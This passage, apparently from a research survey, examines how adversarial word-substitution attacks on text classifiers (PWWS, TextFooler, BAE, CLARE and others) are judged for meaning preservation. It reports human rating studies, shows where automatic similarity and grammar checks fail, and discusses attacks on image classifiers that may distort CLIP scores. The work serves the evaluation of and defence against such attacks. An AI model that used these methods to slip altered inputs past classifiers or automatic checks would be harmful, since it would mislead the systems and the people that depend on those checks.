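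To validate an automatic judge of such edits, researchers would have people judge a random sample of them. The researchers would need to report separately how many harmful edits the automatic judge approves and how many harmless ones it rejects, because a single rate of agreement could be misleading. If 90% of the edits are harmless, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time but catches none of the harmful edits.

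### Synonyms in the wrong sense

An attacker might avoid these problems by taking synonyms from a dictionary. The attack PWWS does this with WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. WordNet lists two relevant senses of "recommend". In a review that says "I highly recommend it", the word means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym. In advice from a travel agent, it means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS puts the synonyms for both senses on one list and may pick any of them.

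Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 word replacements that the PWWS attack made in 4,140 news reports to fool a topic classifier. Only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the original word had in the report, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense and 3.8% were different forms of the same word.

This analysis used no human readers. Software identified the sense of each word in its sentence, and its mistakes would make some good replacements look wrong, so the 75.4% figure may be too high. A replacement with the wrong sense also doesn't necessarily change the label, because a football report with odd word choices is still about sport. The result still shows that an attack can take every replacement from a list of synonyms and produce sentences whose meanings differ from the originals.

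### Thresholds set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether attacks preserve meaning. They tested TextFooler and an attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), here called GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack improves altered texts over many rounds by a process modelled on evolution. The 2018 paper reports that people in a study labelled the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

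For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues randomly sampled 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

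The question probably explains much of the conflict with the 2018 study. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two passages similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning. One review in their data called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which switched the classifier's verdict from negative to positive. A reader would call the two versions similar, but the new verdict is arguably correct.

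Participants did not agree closely. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had answered at random. The averages over hundreds of texts are still informative, but the rating of any single text is rather uncertain.

The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. People judged whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used their answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that limit, they ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 altered texts from each. At 0.98, participants on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also added a grammar checker and ran the attack again.

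| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

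Success fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. People rated only the texts that passed the strict limits, so we don't know how many of the excluded texts preserved the meaning. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that a high word threshold excludes many good synonyms. By the tests used for image distances, the strict limits are close to sufficient on average, but whether they are necessary is unknown. The share of IMDB reviews that an attacker can alter without changing the meaning could be anywhere from roughly 14% to 85%.

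Removing the word threshold raised the attack's success rate on IMDB reviews the most, to 87.1%, even with the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker still in place. That is slightly higher than TextFooler's rate under its original limits. IMDB reviews are long, so swapping a few words probably barely changes the embedding. Removing only the sentence threshold raised the success rate to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. The 0.98 threshold is specific to one encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, and another encoder would need its own.

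Loose limits can make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted worse replacements. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits and tested them on single sentences from film reviews, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

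### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared nine word-replacement attacks on short reviews of films and services. Each of the 378 participants first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, without seeing two versions of the same review. For each, they said whether it was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, each participant compared four other altered reviews with their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

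| Attack | People gave the original label | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
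| All nine | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Untouched texts | 88.8% | | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that participants would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. For four of the nine attacks, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant.

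An attack can change much of a text's meaning without changing the label people give it. People gave texts altered by the Kuleshov attack the original label about as often as they did for untouched texts, but rated how well the meaning was preserved at 2.09, where 2 stands for "somehow". Across the nine attacks, though, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.87, so an attack that preserves meaning better usually preserves the label better too.

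BAE and CLARE come close to the 50% that people would get by guessing. Both use a language network to generate words that fit a given place in the sentence, but a word can fit and still change the meaning. "The food was good" and "The food was awful" are equally fluent. When Chiang and Lee used BERT to generate 30 words for a gap, the 30 included an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. This may also explain why readers suspected BAE and CLARE less often than most of the other attacks, since a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning doesn't look odd to someone who hasn't seen the original.

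FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, and its results partly support the 2018 paper. People usually gave its texts the original label. Its rating for preserving meaning was the highest of the nine attacks, but at 2.67 it was still below "almost" the same.

The number of replaced words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the original label, but people found texts with more replacements less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of changed words, the text equivalent of a 0-norm budget, may therefore help an attacker avoid suspicion without making people more likely to give the original label.

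The results on suspicion agree well with those of Morris and colleagues, whose participants suspected 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the untouched ones. With the strict limits, the participants' accuracy at telling altered sentences from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic scores with human ratings, also found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label.

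Automatic grammar checks do not replace human readers either. Participants in Dyrmishi's study reported that 40.6% of the altered texts contained errors absent from the originals, while LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found errors in only 17.7%. Chiang and Lee made an average of 4.37 verbs ungrammatical in each of 1,039 news reports, but LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per report. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool for their strict limits, so when they report no grammatical errors, this means only that LanguageTool found none.

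Dyrmishi's study covers a single task and English texts of at most 50 words. The researchers chose the texts so that light and heavy alterations were about equally common, which may not match what the attacks usually produce. Participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers would be.

### A semantic score that attacks may distort

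For pictures, researchers often measure content with a CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a description. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) reports evidence that attacks on networks other than CLIP can affect this score.

Hu and colleagues' attack starts from a description such as "boat, specifically, canoe" and steers an image generator towards a picture that a chosen classifier will get wrong. Since there is no original photograph to alter, the description alone determines what the picture should show. They generated pictures against four classifiers at four strengths, which gave 16 batches for each of two tasks. They scored the results with a version of CLIP that uses the vision transformer ViT-B/32, which was not one of the four classifiers.

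One of the four attacked networks, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, like the network that produces the CLIP scores. The CLIP scores depended on whether the attack had targeted ViT-B/16 (p < 0.02), while LPIPS, a learned distance between pictures, showed no clear link. Hu and colleagues infer that the attack on ViT-B/16 also affected CLIP's transformer and distorted its scores.

That is plausible but not certain. Attacks on ViT-B/16 may have damaged the content of the pictures more or less than the other attacks did, in which case the CLIP score correctly reflected a real difference. The LPIPS result is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a small sample can easily miss a real link. Human ratings of how well each picture fits its description would have settled the question, but the researchers collected none.

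To fix this, they have the generator produce a second picture close to the first but without the attack. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier labels the second picture correctly and the attacked one wrongly. They also report how similar the two pictures are, using LPIPS and a version of SSIM. They argue that local similarity is harder to attack than a judgement about content because it depends less on high-level features. But this again assumes that a picture close to a good one must show the same thing, when a small change in the wrong place can remove the object.

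### Would a perfect measure solve classification?

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance matching human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, which is a reason not to expect a perfect measure. The argument has five steps.

1. Suppose that a distance D matches human labels exactly. For any input x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label.
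2. Collect one correctly labelled example of each category.
3. Take any new input x. By step 1, the example from its own category is closer to x than the examples from all the others.
4. Give x the label of the nearest example. This is always the label that people would give.
5. An attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer differs from the human label, so no attack can succeed against this classifier.

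For film reviews, the two examples could be "I loved it" and "I hated it". Anyone with such a distance could tell whether any review is positive or negative, even a sarcastic or misspelled one, by checking which example is closer.

The converse is also true. Given a perfect classifier, one could set the distance between two inputs to 0 if they are identical, 1 if they differ but have the same label, and 2 if they have different labels. This distance is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and meets the condition in step 1.

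The same conclusion holds for a judge that only checks whether two inputs have the same label. If it were always right, researchers could label a new input by comparing it with one example of each category. They would then not need the classifier whose robustness they wanted to test with the judge.

The reasoning is valid, but it starts from the strong assumption that every input has one definite label and that the distance is right about all of them, including inputs far from any text or picture a researcher would test. It also concerns labels and does not carry over directly to meaning. Two favourable reviews usually say different things, so a perfect test for sameness of meaning would usually find that a new review differs from both examples, leaving its label unknown. Such a test would still be very hard to build, since it would have to handle every negation and joke, but this proof does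 not show that it would solve classification.

### Using an imperfect measure

A researcher evaluating an attack knows the original text and its label, whereas a classifier does not. A measure of meaning preservation therefore only has to determine whether a particular edit changed the text's meaning or label. For example, people could check a list of replacements for each sentence in a test set, and a program could then allow only the replacements they approved. If people had also checked the combinations, every text the program allowed would be acceptable, even though the program could not classify new reviews.

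People can estimate how many mistakes an automatic test of meaning makes by reading a sample of the texts it judged. Suppose an attack tries to alter 1,000 reviews, and 300 of the altered versions fool the classifier and pass the test. People read a random 100 of the 300 and judge that 80 keep their meaning. Then the attack fooled the classifier while keeping the meaning in about 240 of the 1,000 reviews, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 26%. The test will also have rejected some texts that kept their meaning, and people can estimate how many by reading a sample of the rejected texts.

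The sample has to come from the attack under study, because an attacker who searches for texts that pass the test will tend to find ones that it passes wrongly. A test that agrees with people on ordinary sentence pairs may do much worse on these texts. Researchers would also need a new sample whenever the attack or the threshold changes. Collecting ratings is affordable for short texts. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts came to $60.
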